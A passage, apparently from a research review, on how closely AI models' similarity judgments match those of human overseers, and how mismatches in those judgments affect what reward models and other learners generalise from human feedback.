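Some scores are also above zero even when two sets of embeddings are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows this for the common form of centred kernel alignment, which compares two similarity matrices entry by entry after subtracting their averages. The score for unrelated embeddings rises with their number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so a larger model can appear better aligned just because its embeddings have more dimensions.

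Measures based on neighbours have a simpler baseline. If two spaces of $n$ items are unrelated, an item's $k$ nearest neighbours in one space include, on average, a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1%. In the four-item example, with one neighbour each, it is a third.

Searching for the best layer also distorts the result. A researcher who compares 30 layers of one model with 30 of another has 900 scores to choose from, and the highest will probably look good even if the models have nothing in common. Comparing a model with people involves fewer scores, but picking the best layer causes the same problem.

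Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They keep one system's items in order, randomly reorder the other's, and recompute the score, repeating this many times. A researcher who reports the best of 900 scores must also take the best of 900 from each shuffle. A score counts as agreement only if it beats nearly all the shuffled scores.

The correction matters for the "Platonic representation hypothesis", a well-known claim that models become more alike as they grow more capable. After correcting, Gröger and colleagues still found that larger vision and language models agreed more about which items are neighbours. However, the trend mostly disappeared in measures of overall structure, and models did not converge on the distances between neighbours. Two later papers dispute how to interpret these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You,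 Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison mixed up whether a measure looks at near or distant items with whether it asks which items are related or how far apart they are. It reports convergence on which items are related, even at large scale, and much less on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the large-scale trend, so the question remains open. All three papers study agreement between models. Researchers comparing models with people should also say whether a score concerns which items are neighbours or how far apart those neighbours are.

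### Looking only at near neighbours

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, introduced a version of RSA that can concentrate on similar items. They rank all the pairs once in each system, as ordinary RSA does, and then give each pair a weight $W_{ij}$. In the simplest version, a pair has weight 1 if either item is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one of the two systems, and 0 otherwise. The score, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, is the correlation of the ranks under those weights:

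$$\frac{\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\left(\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2\right)\left(\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2\right)}}$$

Here $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$ are the pair's ranks in the two systems, minus their weighted averages. When $k$ covers the whole set, every pair counts and the formula gives ordinary RSA.

With $k=1$, only the pairs AB, AC and CD count. The doctor ranks them 1, 2 and 4, and the model ranks them 2, 1 and 4, so the score is 0.79, compared with 0.94 under ordinary RSA. If the model instead swaps AD and BD, which don't count, the score is 1, while ordinary RSA still gives 0.94.

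Two toy cases in Wu and Khosla's paper, each with 20 points in five classes, show how far ordinary and neighbourhood-weighted RSA can diverge. In the first, two systems arrange the points within each class identically but place the classes differently. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA is 1.00 for up to three neighbours, while ordinary RSA is 0.14. In the second, the systems place the classes in the same positions, but the points within each class are shuffled. Ordinary RSA is 0.93, while the weighted score with one neighbour is −0.16. The second case is the one that would worry a developer, because the broad topics are right but the fine distinctions are lost.

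They then applied the measure to 16 language models with published weights, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. On two collections of 10,000 English sentences from the web, ordinary RSA between pairs of models averaged about 0.53. The measure gave a score of about 0.10 for the smallest neighbourhoods and about 0.31 when each neighbourhood contained a fifth of the sentences.

This result compares models only with other models, so it doesn't show that a model and its overseer agree less about similar texts than about dissimilar ones. One comparison with people suggests the opposite: most of the models that Ogg and colleagues tested agreed better with people about words in the same category, such as "cow" and "goat", than about words in different categories.

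The figure of 0.10 also calls for caution. Near pairs have a narrow range of ranks, so errors of a given size lower their correlation more than they lower the correlation over all pairs. The selection rule may also lower the score, since it admits pairs that are close in one model but an ordinary distance apart in the other. That could explain why shuffled points score −0.16 in the toy case rather than 0. Wu and Khosla point out that the score can fall as neighbourhoods grow, as in their first toy case, so the formula doesn't guarantee the rise they observed. Still, shuffled baselines like those Gröger and colleagues use would make the size of the gap easier to judge.

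### Why near neighbours matter for preference pairs

The two answers in a preference pair usually respond to the same prompt, so they share a topic and often much of their wording. This suggests that they tend to lie much closer together than two texts drawn at random, although none of these studies measured the distance.

An overall score barely reflects agreement on such pairs. Suppose a researcher takes 100 prompts with two answers each. The 200 answers form 19,900 pairs, of which only 100, about 0.5%, share a prompt. Suppose also that the overseer and the model both rank these as the 100 closest pairs, but in exactly opposite order. The two dosage replies might be the most different of the 100 for the overseer and the most alike for the model. If the overseer and the model rank all the other pairs identically, the Spearman correlation is still above 0.999999.

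The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues notes that similarity measures are generally based on the assumption that small differences matter less than large ones. This assumption can fail when a system relies on a signal that changes its representation very little.

However, even the smallest neighbourhoods in Wu and Khosla's test contained 50 sentences from a web collection, which might share little beyond a general subject, unlike answers to one prompt. They also built groups of 50 sentences with a known relation and compared how models ordered the distances within each group. The average RSA was 0.50 for sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words and 0.52 for different phrasings of the same task. Agreement was no lower in these groups than among unrelated sentences, where the average was 0.48. It was lower, at 0.33, among sentences with the same grammatical form but different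 content. Which result is the best guide to preference pairs depends on how the two answers differ.

Another of their tests comes closer to the dosage problem, although it included no change of dose. They changed the meaning of sentences while keeping most of the words, and checked whether one model's distances between the original sentences still matched another model's distances from originals to altered versions. Only one kind of change, such as changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", made much difference, lowering the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who advised whom, as in "The president advised the doctor", had almost no effect. Two models' distances can therefore agree closely without reflecting a reversal that a person would find obvious.

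### What a measure for feedback training would need

None of these studies compared overseers with a reward model on preference data, so the requirements below are inferences from their methods and results.

The items should be replies that the trained model produces, grouped by prompt. Ordinary replies may include few pairs with similar wording but different meanings, or the reverse, so a researcher should add edited replies. For each dosage reply, these would be a paraphrase with the same dose and a near-copy with a different dose. The question "Is the 0.5 mg reply closer to the paraphrase or to the 5 mg reply?" then tests the judgment that a label on the 0.5 mg reply depends on.

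The overseers whose labels train the model should answer the questions, and they should judge similarity for the purpose of choosing the better reply. Some questions should appear twice, on different days, to measure how far each overseer agrees with their own earlier answers. This gives a ceiling on agreement for each person as well as for the group.

The researcher should take the machine similarities from the representation that the reward model uses to compute its score, and should choose the layer in advance. The similarities should be measured both before and after training, because training on preference pairs changes the representation. Comparing the two measurements would show whether the labels made the representations of the two doses less similar.

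The score should compare replies within each prompt and average the results over prompts. This also reduces the number of questions needed. Six replies to one prompt make 20 odd-one-out questions, so 100 prompts need 2,000. Mixing all 600 replies would make almost 36 million questions, most of them about replies to different prompts.

Finally, the researcher would have to check that the score predicts something about training. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues stresses that the similarity of two systems' representations does not determine whether they behave alike. A direct test would be to withhold some of the overseers' preference labels and check whether the reward model makes more mistakes on the prompts where its similarity judgments differ most from the overseers'.

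## How far do current models differ from people, and on what?

Most comparisons between models and people use single words or photographs of objects, because large sets of human judgments already exist for them. These comparisons give an idea of how big the gap is and which kinds of similarity models tend to miss, but none of them uses replies written for an overseer to compare.

### Photographs

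The 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no link between how well image models recognize objects and how closely their similarity judgments match people's. Across the models they tested, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs had a correlation of only 0.099 with odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS. Making a network wider or deeper improved its classification but did not reliably improve its agreement with people. The pattern was the same for two other collections of photographs, which people had arranged on a screen.

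The training task mattered more than network size. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 are trained to represent two altered copies of one picture similarly and different pictures differently. They matched human similarity judgments better than three related methods that are not trained to separate different pictures, even though those three classify ImageNet better.

Training data mattered too. The best models had learned from captioned images or from a very large private collection at Google. After the researchers fitted a linear transformation to some of the human answers, these models reached 60% to 61.5% on photographs left out of the fitting, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling of 67.2%. Their remaining errors were mostly on triplets that people also disagreed about, with almost none where people's choices were very consistent. Models trained only on ImageNet made many errors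 even on the consistent triplets. Results differed little across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, and Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show what people and models disagree about. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares dimensions fitted to 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices with dimensions fitted to 20 million choices computed from VGG-16, an older image classifier. Two raters labelled each dimension as semantic (related to food, for example), visual (round or green) or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Such a network might group a lime with a green ball, whereas a person would group it with a banana. Four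 other networks had the same visual bias.

These results concern similarity between different objects. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, studied how different a distorted photograph looks from its original. They took 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and compared people's quality ratings with the distance between a network's representations of the original and the distorted copy. These distances matched people's ratings less closely in larger vision transformers, a common type of image network, than in smaller ones. The match was also weaker when a network was trained on each picture more times, or with stronger augmentation (random alterations to the pictures). Using 13 million different pictures instead of 1.3 million made little difference.

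The changes that usually improve classification made these networks worse at predicting what people see. This is likely because a classifier has to label a blurred dog as a dog, and augmentation trains it to be less sensitive to changes like blur, though the study didn't test this explanation. People notice the blur at once. A developer collecting feedback on picture quality would need a model that is also sensitive to it, while one sorting pictures by subject might not.

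### Training on a few broad classes

If the training task matters so much, an easier task might produce more human-like judgments than a harder one. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by replacing ImageNet's 1,000 classes with between 2 and 64 broad ones. To make the classes, they embedded the images with an existing model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and found the direction along which the embeddings varied most. Splitting the images at the median along that direction gave two classes, and each further direction doubled the number. They then trained networks from scratch to predict each image's class.

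Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched people's THINGS judgments better than the same kind of network trained on all 1,000. They also beat every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large self-supervised model. The advantage over 1,000-class training held for 82% of the objects and in three newer network designs. Training on only 10,000 images with broad labels also beat 1,000-class training on about a million images.

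Some of CLIP's knowledge about images could have reached the networks through the CLIP-derived labels. Mehta and Bonner therefore also made eight classes by hand, from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes still agreed with people better than 1,000-class networks did, though slightly less well than networks trained on the CLIP-derived classes.

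This study used ordinary RSA, which mostly reflects broad distinctions when the items are as varied as these. Plots of the representations show the networks separating animals, food and vehicles much as people do. Mehta and Bonner also broke the results down by category, but they still compared each object with all the others. For a living thing, nearly nine in ten of those comparisons are with something that isn't alive. A network could therefore score well while arranging the animals quite differently from how people do. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that fine-grained recognition needs more than a handful of broad classes, and suggest teaching the broad distinctions first, then the finer ones.

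### Numbers as quantities and as strings

Numbers are a useful test of finer distinctions because they can be compared as strings of digits or as quantities. For example, 499 and 500 have no digits in common but are almost the same quantity. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They asked about each pair in both orders, which took a million questions per model.

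They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. Logarithmic distance is the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and it reflects a finding from psychology that people distinguish large quantities less finely than small ones. After converting both distances to similarities, the researchers fitted

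$$s_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,s^{\text{edit}}_{ij}+\gamma\,s^{\text{log}}_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a model's rating of numbers $i$ and $j$. They repeated the test with prompts that labelled the numbers as integers or as strings of characters. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that each version of the formula explains, averaged over the six models.

| Prompt | Both distances | Logarithmic only | Edit only |
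|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Labelled as integers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Labelled as strings | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The separate figures for the plain prompt add up to more than 0.73 because numbers of similar size often share digits. Adding edit distance to a formula that already includes logarithmic distance shows the contribution of spelling more clearly. It adds about 0.12 for the plain prompt and about 0.08 when the numbers are labelled as integers, so the label reduces the effect of spelling but doesn't remove it.

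Spelling had more influence when the notation was less familiar. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, the share of variation explained by logarithmic distance alone fell from 0.78 in base 10 to 0.34 in base 4, while the share explained by edit distance alone rose from 0.11 to 0.37. For GPT-4o, the first share fell from 0.43 to 0.30 and the second rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Part of the change may come from the fact that these models process each base-10 number up to 999 as a single unit of text, which is probably not true of longer strings like 33213, the base-4 form of 999.

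Marjieh and colleagues compared the models with formulas rather than with new human ratings, so the figures don't directly measure a gap between models and people. A person who is asked how similar 100 and 200 are, without being told the purpose, might also notice the shared zeros. Another of their tests avoids this problem because it has a right answer. A model has to choose which of two concentrations in a test tube is closer to a target. If the target is 331 and the options are 231 and 357, the right answer is 357, but 231 is spelled more like 331, differing by only one digit. The researchers report that spelling can lead models to wrong answers on this test.

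That error resembles the one in the dosage example. The tests used only whole numbers, so they didn't include 0.5, but a model influenced by spelling would also tend to treat 5 mg and 50 mg as alike. The six models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may handle numbers better.

### Words and sentences

Agreement looks better for everyday objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models about the 1,854 THINGS objects. They fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to the choices and found that it grouped objects much as people do. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in a review of such evidence called *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, identify the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and describe the match with the human embedding as strong.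 But Du and colleagues say the representations are "not identical to human ones". In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), choices computed from the representations of a larger model, LLaMA3-70B, also fell short of the noise ceiling.

Models that agree strongly with people on triplets like these mostly agree with them about broad categories. Well under 1% of random THINGS triplets consist of three living things, so the models seldom had to decide which two of three animals were most alike.

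Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, examined why some language models match people more closely than others. They fitted an embedding to each of 77 models' answers about 128 objects and used a Procrustes comparison to measure how much of the human embedding each one explained. Parameter count correlated with this measure at 0.45, so larger models tended to match people better, but it explained nothing further after controlling for other features of the models. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

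Some of that effect may come from the test, because the models had to answer written questions, and a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may answer badly regardless of how it represents the objects. In the few model families with published intermediate versions, agreement also tended to rise after DPO. This suggests that training on preference pairs can move a model's general similarity judgments towards people's, though the sample is too small to show how often this happens.

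A model's general ability only partly predicted how well it agreed with people's similarity judgments. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, had a correlation of 0.74 with agreement, but GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9, agreed with people less than some open models with much lower scores. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, also agreed with people notably well.

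The 77 models that Studdiford and colleagues tested agreed with people more about how furniture or containers relate to one another than about how animals or foods do. This is compatible with Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that image models represented animals and food well, because their triplets tested whether a model puts two animals together and leaves out something else, while Studdiford and colleagues compared the arrangement within each category. A model can recognize that a lion and a rabbit are both animals and still misjudge how alike they are. The models also agreed with people less on words with several meanings.

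Evidence is mixed on whether training on images brings models closer to people. Xinhua (2025) reported that in Du and colleagues' work, models trained on images as well as text made choices more consistent with people's. In Studdiford and colleagues' study, training on images predicted slightly lower agreement with people after accounting for other features, but few of the models were trained on images.

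Whole sentences are closer to what an overseer compares. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) used 240 short sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang such as "This food is gas". In the study, 211 students rated samples of the sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The models rated every sentence on every question, for a total of 9,600 combinations.

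The researchers measured agreement in two ways. They averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated people's averages with the model's. They also treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a list of numbers, computed the distances between sentences and applied RSA. The results below are for the more detailed of two prompts.

| Model | Agreement on average ratings | Agreement on distances (RSA) |
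|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

All four models agreed with people more on the ratings than on the distances, except Llama with the simpler prompt, where agreement was 0.31 for ratings and 0.49 for distances. Agreement was generally higher for plain and emotional sentences than for idioms and slang.

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that models can give similar answers to people while organizing meaning differently. Their results are also consistent with a weaker conclusion, because both scores come from the same ratings and neither uses a model's internal representations. Averaging over a type of sentence hides errors on individual sentences. A model could rate the idioms correctly on average but rate the wrong ones as concerning, which would lower only the agreement on distances. The size of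 the shortfall is unclear because the paper gives the correlation between two groups of people as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another.

Newer and larger models in Google's Gemma series didn't consistently match people better. Agreement on distances among slang sentences rose from 0.43 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.69 for Gemma-4-31B, but for emotional sentences it fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The newest language models in any of these comparisons are Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4, and the strongest models of late 2026 are not included.

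### Are better models converging, and on what?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. If this were true, and people represented reality the same way, the mismatch might disappear without anyone working on it.

The evidence for convergence among models is weaker than it first appeared. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 image-caption pairs, giving the images to vision models and the captions to language models. Across 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, they tested whether agreement rose with the language model's capability. On linear centred kernel alignment, a measure of overall structure, the correlation between agreement and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after their shuffling correction. On a measure of shared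 nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

You et al. dispute that the larger-scale trend disappears, but a rising trend of either kind doesn't mean agreement is already high. In Wu and Khosla's neighbourhood-weighted representational similarity analysis, language models agreed least about the most similar sentences.

Even strong convergence among models would say little about people. Suppose two models' similarities have a correlation of $r_{12}$ with each other, and the first model's have a correlation of $r_{1h}$ with people's. The second model's correlation with people's must then lie between

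$$r_{12}\,r_{1h}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{1h}^2)}$$

If the two models correlate at 0.9 and the first correlates with people at 0.5, the second could correlate with people anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. If the models were nearly identical, both would correlate with people at about 0.5. A shared error, such as treating numbers with similar spelling as similar quantities, could increase the models' agreement with each other.

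The direct comparisons with people don't show steady convergence either. Model size had no reliable effect on agreement with people about objects in the 2022 image study, and greater size lowered agreement about distorted photographs. More capable language models tend to agree with people more, but GPT-5.4 and the Gemma series don't fit this trend neatly.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a good deal of structure but reject the Platonic explanation that this structure reflects reality itself. They point out that all the training data comes from people, or from instruments people built, under conditions on Earth, so the shared structure could reflect those origins instead. That would help explain why models match people's broad categories so well without anyone teaching them to. It would give less reason to expect them to match a particular overseer, because a doctor's sense of which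 doses are alike comes from training that most writers of the training text never had.

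## How does the mismatch change what a reward model learns from feedback?

When a model's similarity judgments differ from the overseer's, some unrated replies will get scores that the overseer would reject. Wynn and colleagues calculated the size of this error for a simple learner whose similarity judgments stay fixed while it learns, and tested the result on people's ratings of 50 acts. A reward model's similarity judgments can change during training, so the calculation applies to reward models only to the extent that those judgments stay the same.

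### Predicting a third rating from two

The learner uses a kernel method called Gaussian process regression. Its prediction for a new act is

$$\hat y=k_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

Here $y$ is the list of ratings so far, $K$ is the similarity matrix of the rated acts, and $k_*$ lists the new act's similarity to each of them. Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ discounts redundant ratings, so penalties for two nearly identical acts count for less than penalties for two dissimilar ones.

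With two rated acts that are equally similar to the new one, the formula becomes

$$\hat y=\frac{c_g\,(y_0+y_1)}{s^2+c_p}$$

where $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two ratings, $c_g$ is the new act's similarity to the rated acts, $c_p$ is the rated acts' similarity to each other, and $s^2$ is the variance, which is also each rated act's similarity to itself.

Suppose the owner of a household robot rates acts on a scale where −1 is harmful and 0 is neutral. The owner has rated stealing candy and stealing a coin −1 each, and this pair of acts has a similarity of 0.6 for both the owner and the robot. The variance is 1. Now consider a new act, stealing a purse. If the owner sees it as very similar to both earlier thefts, with $c_g=0.8$, the owner's similarities predict a rating of $0.8\times(-2)/1.6=-1.0$. If the similarity is only 0.2 in the robot's representation, the robot predicts −0.25. A robot programmed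 to avoid acts with predicted ratings below −0.5 would then steal the purse.

Errors in $c_g$ affect the robot's prediction more than equally large errors in $c_p$. If the robot puts $c_g$ at 0.6 instead of 0.8, it predicts −0.75, which is off by 0.25. If it gets $c_g$ right but puts $c_p$ at 0.4 instead of 0.6, it predicts −1.14, which is off by 0.14. The same ordering holds whenever the variance is 1 and the similarities lie between 0 and 1. For a reward model, $c_p$ corresponds to similarities among the replies that overseers labelled, and $c_g$ to similarities between those replies and the ones the language model will produce later. A developer who measures agreement only on the labelled replies would therefore miss the errors that affect predictions more.

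Wynn and colleagues also connect overall agreement to the error in a single similarity. If the overseer's and the learner's similarities have the same average and the same spread $\sigma$, and correlate at $\rho$, the typical difference between them on one pair is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The typical error is about $0.45\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.9. At 0.4 it is about $1.1\sigma$, which is larger than the spread of the similarities.

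### Tests on simulated and real ratings

Wynn and colleagues first ran simulations. They gave each of 50 imaginary acts a morality score from −3 to 3, and treated two acts as similar if their scores were close. In each round the learner chose from ten of the acts and received the chosen act's score plus random noise. To create a mismatch, the researchers replaced the scores of up to 50 acts with random numbers before computing the learner's similarities. They ran more than 2,300 experiments with three kinds of kernel learner.

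Learners generally earned more reward and committed fewer immoral acts when their similarities agreed more closely with the correct ones (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 with average reward, depending on the kind of learner, and −0.70 to −0.80 with the number of immoral acts). Below a certain level of agreement, they did worse than a baseline that ignored similarity and learned about each act separately. However, the researchers had computed the correct similarities from the same scores the learner was trying to find, so a well-matched learner started with information close to the answers.

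The experiments with real people don't have this problem, because different people supplied the similarities and the values. The 50 acts were short descriptions such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Refuse to pay a taxi after it gives you a ride to work". Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of acts were, and another 200 rated the acts from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, such as morality, honesty or loyalty. Twenty language models supplied the learner's similarities. Sixteen were embedding models, and four were GPT models asked for ratings. None of their similarities agreed closely with people's, with rank correlations from 0.06 for Doc2Vec, an older embedding method, to 0.40 for GPT-4.

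For each model and value, the learner spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the acts and learning from people's ratings of them. It then chose among the other 25 with no further learning, so its choices depended entirely on how it generalized from the earlier ratings. The table shows how strongly a model's agreement with people's similarity judgments correlated with average reward on the new acts. Each column measures agreement over a different set of pairs.

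| Value | All pairs | Pairs of rated acts | Pairs of one rated and one new act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
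| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, the last column has the highest correlation. The formula predicts this, since those pairs correspond to $c_g$.

Difficulty is the exception. The paper describes the effect of agreement on new acts as not statistically significant, but the correlation of −0.24 is larger in size than others it treats as significant, so models with more human-like similarities may have done somewhat worse. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. Another possible reason is that people weren't thinking about difficulty when they judged similarity. Two of the acts are divorcing a wife because she doesn't clean the house every day and refusing to go golfing with her because she forgot to buy chips. People may well find these similarly petty, but a divorce is much harder to go through with.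 If so, human-like similarities help only with values that resemble what people had in mind when they judged similarity.

Agreement mattered less while the learner was still receiving ratings, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.36. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, better agreement even went with slightly more bad acts (those that people rated below 50) in this phase. According to the researchers, the better-matched learners chose more acts just under the cutoff but far fewer severe ones.

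In a control experiment, the researchers tested whether human similarities help regardless of the task by comparing them with similarities based only on the number of characters in each description. On morality, a learner with human similarities averaged 71 on the new acts and made about 18 bad choices in 1,000, while one with length similarities averaged 52 and made about 438. When the reward was the length of the description, length similarities did better during learning, as expected (80 against 70), but slightly worse on new acts (44 against 48). The researchers attribute the result on new acts to how the acts happened to be split.

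All these correlations compare different language models, and a model with more human-like similarities might be better in other ways too. Wynn and colleagues partly addressed this by moving each model's similarity matrix step by step towards the human one. Performance improved for every model, which is better evidence that the similarities themselves made the difference.

The effect was much weaker when language models made the choices themselves. Nine chat models read a list of past acts and rewards and picked the next act. A model's agreement with people's similarity judgments correlated at only 0.10 with its average reward and −0.16 with its number of immoral acts. Most of the models averaged fewer than one immoral act per run, probably because earlier training had already taught them which acts people disapprove of, which left little room for better similarity judgments to help. Feedback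 about something a model hasn't learned, such as one hospital's dosing rules, would be a better test.

### How many more labels does a mismatch cost?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied the effect of a mismatch by counting the answers an overseer must give to show a model where a new item belongs among $n$ familiar ones. The overseer can only answer anchored triplet questions. If the overseer and the model agree on every triplet, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to $d\log n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the space. If they disagree on some triplets, the model will misinterpret some of the answers.

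Sucholutsky and Griffiths compare this to a telegraph line that randomly turns some dots into dashes and dashes into dots. Information theory has an exact formula for how much such a line can carry. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the signals is flipped, each one carries

$$C(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information instead of 1, so the minimum number of answers rises by a factor of $1/C(\varepsilon)$. In the argument, $\varepsilon$ is the share of triplets on which overseer and model disagree. (The paper's formal definition has agreement and disagreement the wrong way round.)

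| Share of triplets flipped | Answers needed, compared with perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times |
| 30% | 8.4 times |
| 40% | 34 times |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 times |

As the share of flipped answers grows, the number of examples a learner needs rises slowly at first and then very steeply. At 50%, the answers are no better than coin tosses. Above 50%, they become useful again, because a learner who knows that most answers are flipped can flip them back. Performance should therefore follow a U shape, with learners at either extreme needing few examples and those in the middle needing many. Class labels can be rewritten as sets of triplets, so the same prediction applies to learning a new category from a few labelled examples.

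To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared the similarity judgments of 491 image models with over 425,000 judgments from about 1,200 people. They then trained small classifiers on each model's embeddings, using 1 to 80 labelled pictures per category. The models that agreed most with people learned new categories best, and those with near-average agreement often did worse than those that agreed least. The same pattern appeared on photographs chosen because most image models misclassify them. The five models that agreed most with people labelled 60% of these correctly, the five nearest the average 10%, and the five that agreed least 31%.

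These results support the benefit of high agreement better than they support the U shape. In the theorem, performance is worst when overseer and model agree on half the triplets, which is chance level. The researchers instead looked at how far each model's agreement was from the average of the 491 models. A model well below that average may still agree with people on more than half the triplets, in which case the theorem predicts that it will do worse than the average model. The models with low agreement and good results may be good for other reasons. One family, BEiT, had very low agreement throughout and learned well from few examples.

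The benefit of high agreement is also limited. The researchers estimate that agreement predicts about 20% of the variation in how well models learn from one example per category. The link was weaker for grayscale pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs that people had judged. Similarly, agreement about photographs or single words may be a poor guide to how a reward model will learn from medical replies. The labels in this test also named objects rather than recording preferences.

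### When the errors follow a pattern

Real mismatches tend to follow a pattern, unlike the random signal flips on the telegraph line. A model that gives little weight to doses will repeatedly misjudge them in the same way.

The overall rate of disagreement can then be misleading. Suppose that 10 of every 100 triplets depend on the dose, and the model gets exactly those 10 wrong. The formula for a 10% flip rate implies that 1.9 times as many answers would be enough. But the other 90 triplets need no extra answers, and extra answers for those 10 don't help because the model makes the same error on each one.

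The robot shows the same problem with ratings. If the owner penalises $n$ thefts, all rated −1 and all with a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.2 to stealing a purse, the Gaussian process predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{-0.2\,n}{1+0.6\,(n-1)}$$

for the purse. (This follows from the general formula above. The version that Wynn and colleagues print for many acts seems to contain an error, since it doesn't give their own two-act formula when $n$ is 2.) Two penalties give −0.25, ten give −0.31, and no number of them can take the prediction below −0.33. The owner would do better to penalise one act that the robot does see as similar to stealing a purse, such as stealing a handbag.

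However, a patterned error is easier to correct than a random one once somebody has found the pattern, which is why the table above gives the same figure for 90% as for 10%. But the learner has to be able to represent the pattern, and a kernel learner with fixed similarities can't.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied a patterned mismatch in inverse reinforcement learning, a related setting where the machine gets no labels and infers what people want from what they do. In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food. Watching her make the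 same trip every day would make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

One study used a maze game in which some walls had gaps, called notches, that a player could walk through. One program inferred only which of two goals the player preferred, while another also inferred whether the player understood the notches. The programs did about equally well when the player understood the notches. When the player didn't, and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the simpler program confidently picked the wrong goal. The other program picked the right one, as did 70 of 100 human participants. In each of the three easier cases, 98 or 99 participants were right.

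The paper also gives an upper limit on how much reward a machine can lose by ignoring the person's simplified picture of the task:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

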